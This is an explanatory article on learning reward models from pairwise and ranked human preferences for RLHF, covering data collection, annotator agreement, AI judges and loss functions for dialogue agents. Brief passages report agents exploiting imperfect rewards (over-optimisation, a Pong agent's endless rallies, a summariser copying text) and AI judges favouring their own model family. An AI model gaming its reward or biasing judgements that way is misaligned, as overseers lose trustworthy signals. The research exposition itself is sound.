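# Learning Reward Functions from Ranked Preferences: Pairwise and Listwise Objectives and Their Use in Training Dialogue Agents

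## What a learned reward is and how it fits into training

A reward model is a function that takes a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's reply, and returns a number for how good it is. Developers collect judgements of the form "this reply is better than that one" and fit a neural network to them, rather than writing the function by hand. They then train a dialogue agent to produce replies that the network scores highly. This last step is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards the ones that earn more reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained this way.

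A judgement can be a choice between two replies or a ranking of a longer list. A pairwise objective fits the reward model to two replies at a time, while a listwise objective fits it to a whole ranking. The choice of objective can therefore change the reward model learned from the same judgements, which can in turn change the agent trained with it.

### One request and two replies

Suppose a user tells a dialogue agent that they need a cheap hotel with parking in the north of the city for Friday. The agent could name a guesthouse that fits and ask how many nights the user wants to stay. Or it could write a paragraph praising the city's hotels and recommend one in the centre. Almost anyone would prefer the first reply.

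The policy is the model that produces the replies. It assigns a probability to every possible reply given the conversation so far, so the same request can get the guesthouse reply one time and the city-centre reply another. A trajectory is the whole sequence of user inputs and agent responses, for example one in which the user answers the question about nights, the agent makes the booking and the user says thanks. The reward is the number that training tries to raise, and it can be assigned to a single reply or to the whole trajectory.

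A video game rewards the player with points, but a conversation has no built-in score, so a reward model supplies one. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the model as taking the place of the environment that provides rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. Given the request, it might score the guesthouse reply 1.8 and the city-centre reply −0.4. Only the difference between the scores carries information about the preference, so adding ten to both leaves the predicted choice unchanged.

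It is hard to write a scoring formula by hand. A point for naming a hotel doesn't separate the two replies, since both name one. A point for the right district does, but it is useless when the next user wants a train. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the same argument about robots. It is unclear how to express "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensors, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

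Asking people for marks out of ten avoids the formula, but it requires raters to keep a private scale steady over hundreds of items. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one, so raters can usefully judge replies they could not have written. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as one of the main reasons the method works.

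The price is that a comparison is only relative. The preferred reply may still be wrong, and sometimes every reply on offer is.

### The order of training

Training a dialogue agent starts with a pretrained language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Such a model continues text rather than answering questions. When Lambert gives the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a plant-breeding convention. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented model that has also been through the later training stages, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

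Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of requests with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning. The model then produces two or more replies to each of many prompts, and people say which they prefer. Replies from the model in training, or from a closely related one, are more useful here than replies from unrelated systems, because replies differ characteristically from model to model and the reward model will have to score those of the model in training.

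The next step is to train the reward model. It is usually another language model, often a copy of the instruction-tuned one, with a small added layer that turns its internal state into one number. Training most often uses a loss derived from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, and it adjusts the reward model until preferred replies tend to score higher than rejected ones.

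In the last stage, the policy writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and optimising heavily for its scores can make replies worse (over-optimisation).

Early recipes used little data by the standards of language modelling. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones, used roughly 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts with comparisons for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

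The standard set-up simplifies dialogue by treating a prompt and a single reply as the whole episode. The reply gets a score, and the next prompt comes from a dataset, unaffected by what the policy just wrote. This works tolerably well for a general-purpose chat assistant, since users ask it about anything and many of their questions need only one answer. It works less well for a task-oriented agent, which helps a user finish something definite, such as booking a hotel or finding a train, over several turns. If the agent forgets to ask about parking in its second turn, the mistake may surface only in the fifth. Its success can also be judged at the end of the conversation, when the booking is right or wrong, whereas a chat assistant's answer to a request for advice has no such end point.

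Training can also be offline or online. In offline training, the policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded dialogues. This is cheap and doesn't expose users to the agent's mistakes while it learns, but the policy gets no direct evidence about replies outside the recordings. In online training, the policy keeps generating new replies and receiving scores for them. The InstructGPT recipe is online in this sense, even though people finish judging before the policy starts to train. Some authors instead use the two terms to distinguish whether human judgements keep arriving during training, and Christiano and colleagues use "online" in this way.

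### From lifted weights to search engines

The statistics behind learning rewards from comparisons are much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, about a single observer who compares stimuli two at a time and may not call them equal. The law relates the psychological distance between two stimuli to the probability that the observer will tell them apart correctly in a single comparison. The observer's verdicts are split when two weights feel nearly alike and almost unanimous when they feel very different, so the proportion of verdicts each way can measure the distance. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone listed lifted weights, grey papers and line lengths as the conventional stimuli, and said that each pair should ideally be judged several hundred times.

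Thurstone also applied his equation to the relative seriousness of offences, as he described in *The Measurement of Value*. This is close to what a reward model does. No physical scale measures how serious an offence is or how good a reply is, but people can say which of two offences is more serious or which of two replies is better, and a scale can be derived from the pattern of their answers.

In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the version that reward models now use. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of both items' strengths. An item of strength 3 should beat an item of strength 1 three times in four. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model for tournament results in the 1920s, and Elo chess ratings use an equivalent formula. Agresti (1992) opens with an example of wine-tasters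 comparing brands of chardonnay in pairs. In his later review, *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the main fields of application.

Ranking five items gives more information than comparing two. The model for rankings comes from R. Duncan Luce's work on choice (1959) and Robin Plackett's on permutations (1975), and it treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best item, with each item's chance of being picked proportional to its strength, then picks the best of those left, and so on. With only two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. Luce contributed the model's central assumption, that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. This is a strong assumption about people, and a listwise loss based on the model relies on it.

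These models entered large-scale machine learning through search engines, which have to learn from examples how to order many documents for a given query. Researchers called this problem learning to rank and came to group their methods by how many documents the training loss covers at a time. Pointwise methods predict a relevance score for each document separately. Pairwise methods learn which of two documents should rank higher. RankNet, a pairwise method from Microsoft Research in 2005, passes the difference between two scores through a curve such as the logistic function, which gives the Bradley-Terry form. Listwise methods use the whole list at once. They include ListNet, which appeared in 2007, and ListMLE, which built on it in 2008.

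Listwise methods have often beaten pairwise ones on search benchmarks, but this advantage may not carry over to reward models. A search engine uses scores only to order results, so any scores that give the right order will do. Reinforcement learning is also affected by the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model that ranks every reply correctly but exaggerates some of those gaps could still push the policy in a poor direction.

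### From comparisons to reinforcement learning

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind brought the pairwise model into modern reinforcement learning. Others had trained agents from human preferences before, but in much simpler settings. The new system ran three processes at once: a policy acted in a simulated world, a person compared pairs of short video clips of its behaviour, and a reward model was trained to fit the comparisons so far. The policy trained on the reward model's current predictions. The person could also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them.

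The reward model scored each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of its moments' scores. The person therefore never had to point out which moments were good, because the model learned this from many comparisons. In the same way, judgements of whole dialogues could train a model that scores individual turns.

Clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as an agent with access to the true reward. Results on the seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the driving game Enduro, human feedback produced better results than the standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, since raters gave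 credit for any progress towards overtaking. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no built-in score, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves, and each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, so the experiments are better evidence that the method can work than that it works reliably.

Two of the follow-up tests are relevant to choosing what to ask people. Both used simulated raters who always answered according to the true reward. One test compared fitting the model to comparisons with fitting it to the true reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of rewards varies widely, but neither method was consistently better on Atari. The other test collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In Pong, this sometimes produced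 an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to endless rallies. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the goal.

Choosing how much behaviour to show at once involves a trade-off. In the 2017 experiments, a longer clip gave the model more information per comparison but less per frame. A survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), notes that feedback on whole stretches of behaviour can be very sparse but saves a great deal of human effort. Recent methods still use short segments. *PAWS* (2026) does so on the ground that people's preferences over long trajectories are hard to obtain reliably. *SP3O* (2026) also compares segments, but updates the policy without fitting a reward model. The same trade-off applies to dialogue, where people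 can judge a single reply quickly but may miss a mistake that matters later, and a whole conversation takes a long time to read.

Starting in 2019, researchers applied the method to language models, first for small text tasks, then for summarisation, and by 2022 for following instructions in general.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some replies can be scored without a reward model. If a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from the reply and compare it with 77. If it asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, a test suite can run the function. Lambert contrasts these cases with a request to explain opportunity cost, where a score has to reflect clarity, completeness and helpfulness, and no program can look up the answer. Training on tasks that can be checked this way is called reinforcement learning with verifiable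 rewards. It uses the same loop as before, with a checking function in place of the learned score.

A check is attractive because it does not inherit the errors of a model fitted to noisy opinions. Lambert says that most set-ups using checks leave out the learned reward because these set-ups are robust to over-optimisation. That seems fair for a sum with one right answer, but it is less obvious for software, since a program can pass every test and still be unreadable or fail on an input that nobody tested.

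The line between learned rewards and automatic checks is not always sharp. Developers sometimes use labels from a checker to train an outcome reward model, a network that predicts whether an answer is correct. With booking agents, only part of the performance can be checked automatically. A database can confirm that a guesthouse is in the north and has parking, but it does not record whether the user found the conversation tiresome.

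As of September 2026, Lambert assigns preference rewards to style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and checkable rewards to mathematics, code and scientific problems. Most of the recent innovation, and a fast-growing share of the computing budget, has gone to checkable rewards. But models trained heavily on checkable problems still use large amounts of RLHF, and the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model of 2025, ends with a stage that mixes both kinds of reward. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish full training details, so this division is best documented for models with open recipes.

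## Collecting pairwise choices and rankings

When no program can check a reply, someone has to judge it. Developers choose who judges, which replies the judge sees, and what kind of judgment to ask for. These choices limit what a reward model can learn, regardless of the training objective.

### Who judges, and at what price

Early experiments with language models relied on hired labellers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text, using preference judgements bought from the data company Scale AI. The labellers worked from written instructions and about 100 examples labelled by the researchers. For summaries, the instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying. The trained model copied whole sentences most of the time, and labellers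 still chose its summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The researchers suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copied text, a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate.

Harder requests need judges who can tell a right answer from one that only sounds right. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an open NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge scientific answers and work experience in software engineering to judge code. They could search the internet but not consult a language model. They saw the whole conversation but judged only the last reply, so their labels do not cover mistakes in earlier turns. Expert judgement can be slow. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared finished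 work from their own occupation, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

Some comparisons depend on things only the user knows. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports on 87 people who compared pairs of replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. When the model had ordinary instructions about using those facts, people preferred the personalised reply 38.7% of the time and the non-personalised one 41.9% of the time, and otherwise rated the two about the same. An AI judge with access to the same facts matched the users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it picked the personalised reply much more often than they did.

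The participants earned $14 an hour for a task of about half an hour, or just under 50 cents for each of 15 pairs. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the price of 1,000 labels from AI models at $6, about 50 times less than from people, which implies roughly 30 cents per human label. The price per label doesn't cover all the costs of collecting data. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes a typical contract for human data as costing about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out while the goals and methods are still changing.

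A few comparisons need no judge. In one of Lambert's examples, a model describes the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lower-case letters and once without, and a program marks the reply that follows the instruction as better. An automatic metric can also rank whole booking dialogues.

### One choice or a whole ranking

A labeller has to read the request, and every earlier turn of a long dialogue, whether there are two replies to compare or five. Asking about more replies at once yields more comparisons from that reading, which is why Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four. Picking the best reply gives three of the six possible pairwise comparisons, since the winner is preferred to each of the others, but leaves the order of the other three unknown. A full ranking gives all six but requires more careful reading.

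The table gives the maximum information, in bits, that each form of answer can convey. This maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely.

| Form of answer | Possible answers | Limit in bits | Pairs put in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1.0 | 1 of 1 |
| Better of two, with three strengths each way | 6 | 2.6 | 1 of 1 |
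| Best of four | 4 | 2.0 | 3 of 6 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Ranking of five | 120 | 6.9 | 10 of 10 |

A ranking of K replies implies K(K−1)/2 pairwise choices, so ranking five replies gives ten. These choices are not independent, because a ranking rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ten separate choices have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, but a ranking allows only 120 of them, so it holds at most 6.9 bits rather than 10. Someone who compares two replies at a time can sort five replies with at most seven well-chosen comparisons, which determine the remaining pairs.

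One mistake in a ranking can also reverse several pairs. Suppose the correct order of five replies to a hotel request is A, B, C, D, E, but the labeller overlooks that the hotel in E has no parking and ranks E first. This reverses four of the ten pairs. If a different person had judged each pair, one oversight would have reversed only one. In general, moving a single reply k places from its correct position reverses k pairs. A developer who splits rankings into pairs and treats each pair as independent evidence will therefore be too confident in the result.

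### Ties, strengths and ratings

When annotators must choose between two equally good replies, the resulting label looks the same as one that reflects a real preference. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, avoids this with a tie button. The eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude had no midpoint, so annotators had to favor one reply.

HelpSteer3 lets annotators choose among three strengths of preference in each direction. They can't choose a tie, but they can reject both replies as invalid. Ties can still result when Wang and colleagues average the answers. For example, two slight preferences for one reply and one slight preference for the other average to a third of a point, which rounds to zero. The dataset includes these tied pairs, but Wang and colleagues leave them out when they train reward models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses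 a stricter filter. Of its 821 usable judgements, 148 were ties, and it fitted the model to only the 291 pairs with a clear preference.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, on HelpSteer3, strong judgements from some annotators predict which reply a held-out annotator prefers. Strength labels therefore carry information, but this doesn't show that the step from "slightly better" to "better" equals the next step up, or that a strength can be read as a probability. Annotators from different vendors may also use the scale differently. Labels from Scale AI's annotators peak at "better" in each direction, while those from a second vendor, Translated, cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that vendors train people to answer more or less boldly, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier, with smaller differences between the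 replies. Losses that use strength labels as margins are affected by these inconsistencies as well as by the useful information in the labels.

A rating scores each reply separately, so it can record that both replies are bad. But absolute scores are hard to keep consistent, as Ziegler and colleagues also found. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is quicker, but it gives at most one bit and no comparison. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" and stores ratings separately, so much of the information that richer formats collect is never used to train the reward model.

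### How often judges agree

When picking the best of four replies, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. They agreed with the hired labellers less often, 38% of the time when the task was to continue a story cheerfully and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts. This disagreement made it hard to check the labellers' work, because a labeller who chose differently might have been careless or might just have had another opinion.

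Recent agreement figures for pairs are higher, but so is the agreement expected by chance. The professionals in GDPval agreed 70.8% of the time when they compared human work with a model's. The measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two graders answering at random would score 50% if they never used ties, and about 56% if they used all three answers equally often. Each comparison took more than an hour of expert attention, and agreement was 15 to 21 points above these chance levels.

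People don't always agree with themselves either. Ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% for the 46 comparisons where they had first answered "much better" and 59% for the 29 where they had answered "slightly better". A gap in that direction is expected, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

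Larger panels often disagree. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators each chose one of four labels, and all three agreed 39% of the time. The paper compares this with the 6.25% expected from random answers, but chance agreement would be closer to 25% if annotators seldom used two of the labels. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that five annotators were unanimous on about a quarter of items.

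Agreement rates can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time, but the rate rises to 90% if a tie is counted as compatible with either choice. *TaP* (2025) also allowed ties and reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs.

Many datasets report Cohen's kappa instead, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The version usually used for preference data penalises disagreements more the further apart the answers are. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair, and finds diverging preferences in about 39% of its pairs. HelpSteer3 reaches 0.890, but Wang and colleagues collected three to five answers per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still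 lay more than two points apart. This filtering would make even random answers look more consistent, so the figure applies only to the cleaned dataset and doesn't measure how well three new annotators would agree. Quality checks can also make a large difference. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation.

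*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that some of this disagreement can reflect ambiguous wording or different values rather than error. One user may want the hotel agent to book straight away, while another wants to see three options first. If developers keep only the majority answer, the reward model learns the majority's preference as if everyone shared it. If they drop the disputed pairs instead, they lose the evidence that people differ.

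### Which replies to compare

Agreement depends on the replies as well as the judges. Ziegler and colleagues took all four replies from the same model and noted that similar outputs often have no clear winner. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a language model to screen 100 candidate pairs per person and keep the 15 with the most substantial differences, so its 68% agreement would probably have been lower on everyday pairs.

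Pairing good replies with terrible ones raises agreement between annotators but gives the reward model little new information. Suppose the model already gives a helpful reply a 98% chance of beating one in the wrong language. If that estimate is right, the label provides only 0.14 bits on average, because it almost always confirms the prediction. A label on a pair predicted at 50% would provide a full bit, but that bit is random noise if the prediction is 50% because people are evenly split. The most useful pairs are those where the reward model is unsure and people agree. This argument rests on arithmetic, and how much it matters in practice depends on the data.

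The responses in a lopsided pair also tend to differ in many ways, so a model may be able to fit the label from length or layout alone. Conflicting labels can also lead a model to rely on superficial cues. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposing preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format.

Developers control the quality gap between replies partly by choosing which models write them. HelpSteer3 pairs replies from two different models out of a pool of 17. *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses 12 models, ranging from Llama 2 to the GPT-4 series, to include both strong and weak answers. Sampling only from the model being trained keeps the data relevant but gives closer and noisier pairs.

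### Labels from AI models

An AI judge is a language model that reads a request and two replies, then names the better reply. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 65% of the time, while people agreed with each other 66% of the time. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of replies, excluding prompts with an objectively correct answer. The three models agreed with people 68% to 70.5% of the time.

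A model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still be a worse judge than a person. If 80% of people prefer one reply, two people picked at random will agree 68% of the time, while a judge that always gives the majority answer will agree with a random person 80% of the time. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed exactly with people 64% and 65% of the time, compared with 44% between people, but ties account for many of the mismatches both between models and people and between people.

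Agreement is higher under favourable conditions. For OpenGenAlign, OpenAI's o3 model labelled each pair three times, and its majority label matched that of three human annotators on 81% of 300 pairs. Voting had removed some noise from both the human and model labels, the annotators and the model used the same four criteria, and the candidates differed widely in quality. *TaP* reports agreement of up to 90% between people and models.

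AI judges agree more with each other (about 82% of the time in tests by Wedgwood and colleagues) than with people, so adding more AI judges will not average away the preferences they share. For example, all three models favoured concrete, measurable advice over flexibility, while people leaned the other way. On academic and legal advice from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time, which is worse than chance and suggests a systematic difference or a mistake in coding the labels. A single AI judge can also be too consistent, so Dubois and colleagues used 13 simulated annotators and randomly flipped a quarter of their labels to imitate human variability.

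The order of the replies also affects the verdict. Several recent models tend to favour the second reply, contrary to the common warning that AI judges favour the first. When Wedgwood and colleagues randomised the order, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second reply 61% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-5.1 and 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. *BayesJudge* (2026) compares judges on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs and chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave only 142 order-dependent verdicts in all. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), however, found that Gemini 3.5 Flash favoured whichever video edit came first. Reviewing earlier studies, *DIAL* (2026) notes that the effect varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) cites the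 gap in quality between the replies as a factor.

Showing each pair in both orders exposes position bias, and a flipped verdict can be recorded as a tie. This doubles the number of questions, but AI labels are cheap. Repeating the question in the same order doesn't expose the bias. In *MEDit-Bench*, the judge's verdicts agreed 83–87% of the time across repeated runs but shifted dramatically when the videos swapped places.

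Swapping the order of the replies doesn't correct a judge's preference for its own family of models. GPT-5.1 chose replies from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did, though Wedgwood and colleagues think its treatment of harmful requests explains part of the gap. Other judges underrate their own replies. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark.

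Developers can also use human labels to guide the AI judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, retrieving relevant examples for the labelling model raised its agreement with the original human labels by six to seven percentage points. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading GDPval, but offers an automated grader as a cheaper substitute. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

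## Fitting a reward model to pairs

Once developers have reduced their labels to a chosen and a rejected reply, they need a rule that turns thousands of such pairs into scores. The usual rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model. With p for an item's strength, it is

P(i beats j) = p<sub>i</sub> / (p<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub>).

### From strengths to a loss

A strength has to be positive, but a neural network can output any number. Writing each strength as p = e<sup>r</sup> solves this, and r becomes the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e<sup>r<sub>i</sub></sup> then gives

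P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>)</sup>) = σ(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The guesthouse reply from the first section scored 1.8 and the city-centre reply −0.4, so the gap is 2.2 and the predicted chance that a judge prefers the guesthouse reply is 90%.

Training follows the principle of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network's parameters so that the observed labels are as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset is a product of many small factors. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. For a prompt x with chosen reply y<sub>c</sub> and rejected reply y<sub>r</sub>, the loss is

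L = −log σ(Δ), where Δ = r(x, y<sub>c</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>r</sub>).

Minimizing this loss is logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Some papers write the loss equivalently as log(1 + e<sup>−Δ</sup>), where Δ is the difference in reward.

Suppose the network scores the chosen reply one point above the rejected one. The predicted probability of the label is then 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so this pair pushes the two scores apart with a weight of 0.269. If the network instead scores the rejected reply one point higher, the loss is 1.313 and the weight is 0.731. If it scores the chosen reply three points higher, the weight falls to 0.047. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the network gets wrong or can barely separate.

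The weight never reaches zero, though, so with only one label on a pair, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. When judges disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite gap. If 73.1% of them prefer one reply and the rest prefer the other, that gap is about 1.

Reward datasets rarely contain repeated judgements of this kind. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had each taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A reply in a reward dataset typically appears in one comparison, so the network can only estimate its score by treating it like similar replies elsewhere in the data. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward differences approach the true ones if the true reward varies smoothly with the features of the text.

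### What the pairs leave undetermined

Adding a constant k to both scores changes neither the loss nor its gradient, since (r<sub>c</sub> + k) − (r<sub>r</sub> + k) = r<sub>c</sub> − r<sub>r</sub>. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt if each comparison is between replies to the same prompt.

Such data therefore can't show whether a hotel reply that scores 2 is better than a train reply that scores 1, or where acceptable replies begin. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that its best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 on a benchmark, and that a score has to be compared with the scores of other replies to the same prompt. In a real network the constants are not entirely free, because the same weights produce every score, but they depend on the network and its training rather than on anything people said.

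Multiplying every score by a constant changes the predicted probabilities, so the labels constrain the overall scale. If two responses' scores differ by 1, doubling every score raises the predicted probability that the higher-scored response is preferred from 0.731 to 0.881.

The scores are also ambiguous when the comparisons don't link up. If judges compare only A with B and C with D, the labels alone don't show how A ranks against C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a measure of this called connectivity. It is low when two candidate score functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still differ on the replies that matter later.

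They tried the measure on four real datasets, fitting a linear scoring layer to 10,000 pairs from each and testing the layer on UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions and replies. Two safety-focused datasets had large score gaps but low connectivity to the test set, and training on them gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP, which is drawn from Reddit, had smaller gaps and the highest connectivity, and gave 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%. The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish a general law, and the test labels came from another reward model.

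### The network that produces the score

The reward model takes the prompt and reply together as input. Its scoring layer is usually a linear layer that replaces the one that predicts words. It computes the score from the language model's internal state at the last token that isn't padding, often an end-of-text marker. These language models process text from left to right, so only the final state can reflect the whole reply.

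During training, the same network scores the chosen and rejected replies separately, and the loss uses the difference between the two scores. After training, the network can score a single reply. Lambert reports that developers most often make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. This fits the arithmetic above, since with one label per pair, further passes would keep widening the score gap between replies that the network already ranks in the right order.

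### Scoring a whole dialogue

When the judgement covers a whole dialogue, the reward model can score each turn and add up the scores, as Christiano and colleagues did for the moments of a video clip. If R(τ) is the sum of the turn rewards in trajectory τ, the chance that people prefer τ to τ′ is σ(R(τ) − R(τ′)), and the loss has the same form as before.

Because the rewards are summed, one comparison pushes up the reward of every turn in the preferred dialogue and pushes down the reward of every turn in the rejected one by the same amount, whichever turns decided the preference. Suppose two agents greet the user and say goodbye in the same way, but only one asks about parking. The pushes on the shared turns roughly cancel, while nothing offsets the push on the question about parking. Over many dialogues, turns that appear more often in preferred dialogues than in rejected ones end up with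 higher rewards.

Comparisons of total reward can't identify a unique reward for each turn. A three-turn dialogue with a total of 3 could have turn rewards of 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0 and 3, and both would fit the comparison equally well. If an agent always confirms the district just before it asks about parking, moving a point from one turn to the other changes no total. More generally, one can add to each turn's reward a value for the state of the conversation at the end of that turn, and subtract the value for the state at its start. In the total, these values all cancel except those for the start and end of the dialogue. The labels can't distinguish between these divisions, so the network's architecture and training determine which one it learns.

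This kind of reshuffling does no harm if policy training weights all turns equally and raises the expected total. It matters when training gives less weight to later rewards or improves one turn at a time, because a reward on the wrong turn then strengthens the wrong behaviour.

Differences in dialogue length also complicate the fit. Adding a constant to the reward of every turn doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but adding 1 per turn raises the total for an eight-turn booking dialogue by three points more than for a five-turn one. The reward model can therefore learn a general preference for short or long conversations from a few features of the training data.

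### Using more than the direction of a choice

The standard loss uses only which reply annotators preferred, but several variants use more of what they recorded, or use it differently. In the table, q is the share of judges who prefer the first reply, m is the strength of a preference, s is a rating of one reply, and ν controls how common ties are.

| Variant | Loss | Information used |
|---|---|---|
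| Standard Bradley-Terry | −log σ(Δ) | Which reply won |
| Soft label | −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ) | How the judges split |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | Strength, as a required gap |
| Scaled | −m log σ(Δ) | Strength, as a weight |
| Tie | −log [ν / (e<sup>Δ/2</sup> + e<sup>−Δ/2</sup> + ν)] | That the judge called a tie |
| Regression | (r − s)<sup>2</sup> | A rating of each reply |
| Classification | −log σ(r<sub>c</sub>) − log σ(−r<sub>r</sub>) | Whether each reply won, ignoring its opponent |

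A soft label stops a gap from growing indefinitely. If two of three judges prefer a reply, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The same loss works when the label comes from a numerical metric instead of a vote, as in CASPI, a method for training booking agents.

Margins and scaling both use strength labels, but the margin loss keeps widening gaps that are already in the right order, while the scaled loss concentrates on correcting strongly preferred pairs that are in the wrong order. For a pair labelled "much better", with m = 3, and a correct gap of 3, the gradient weight is 0.5 under the margin loss and 0.14 under the scaled loss. If the network has the order wrong by one point, the weights are 0.98 and 2.19. Scaling has the same effect as repeating a pair m times. Meta used margins for Llama 2 and dropped them for Llama 3, which Lambert attributes to diminishing improvements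 at larger scale.

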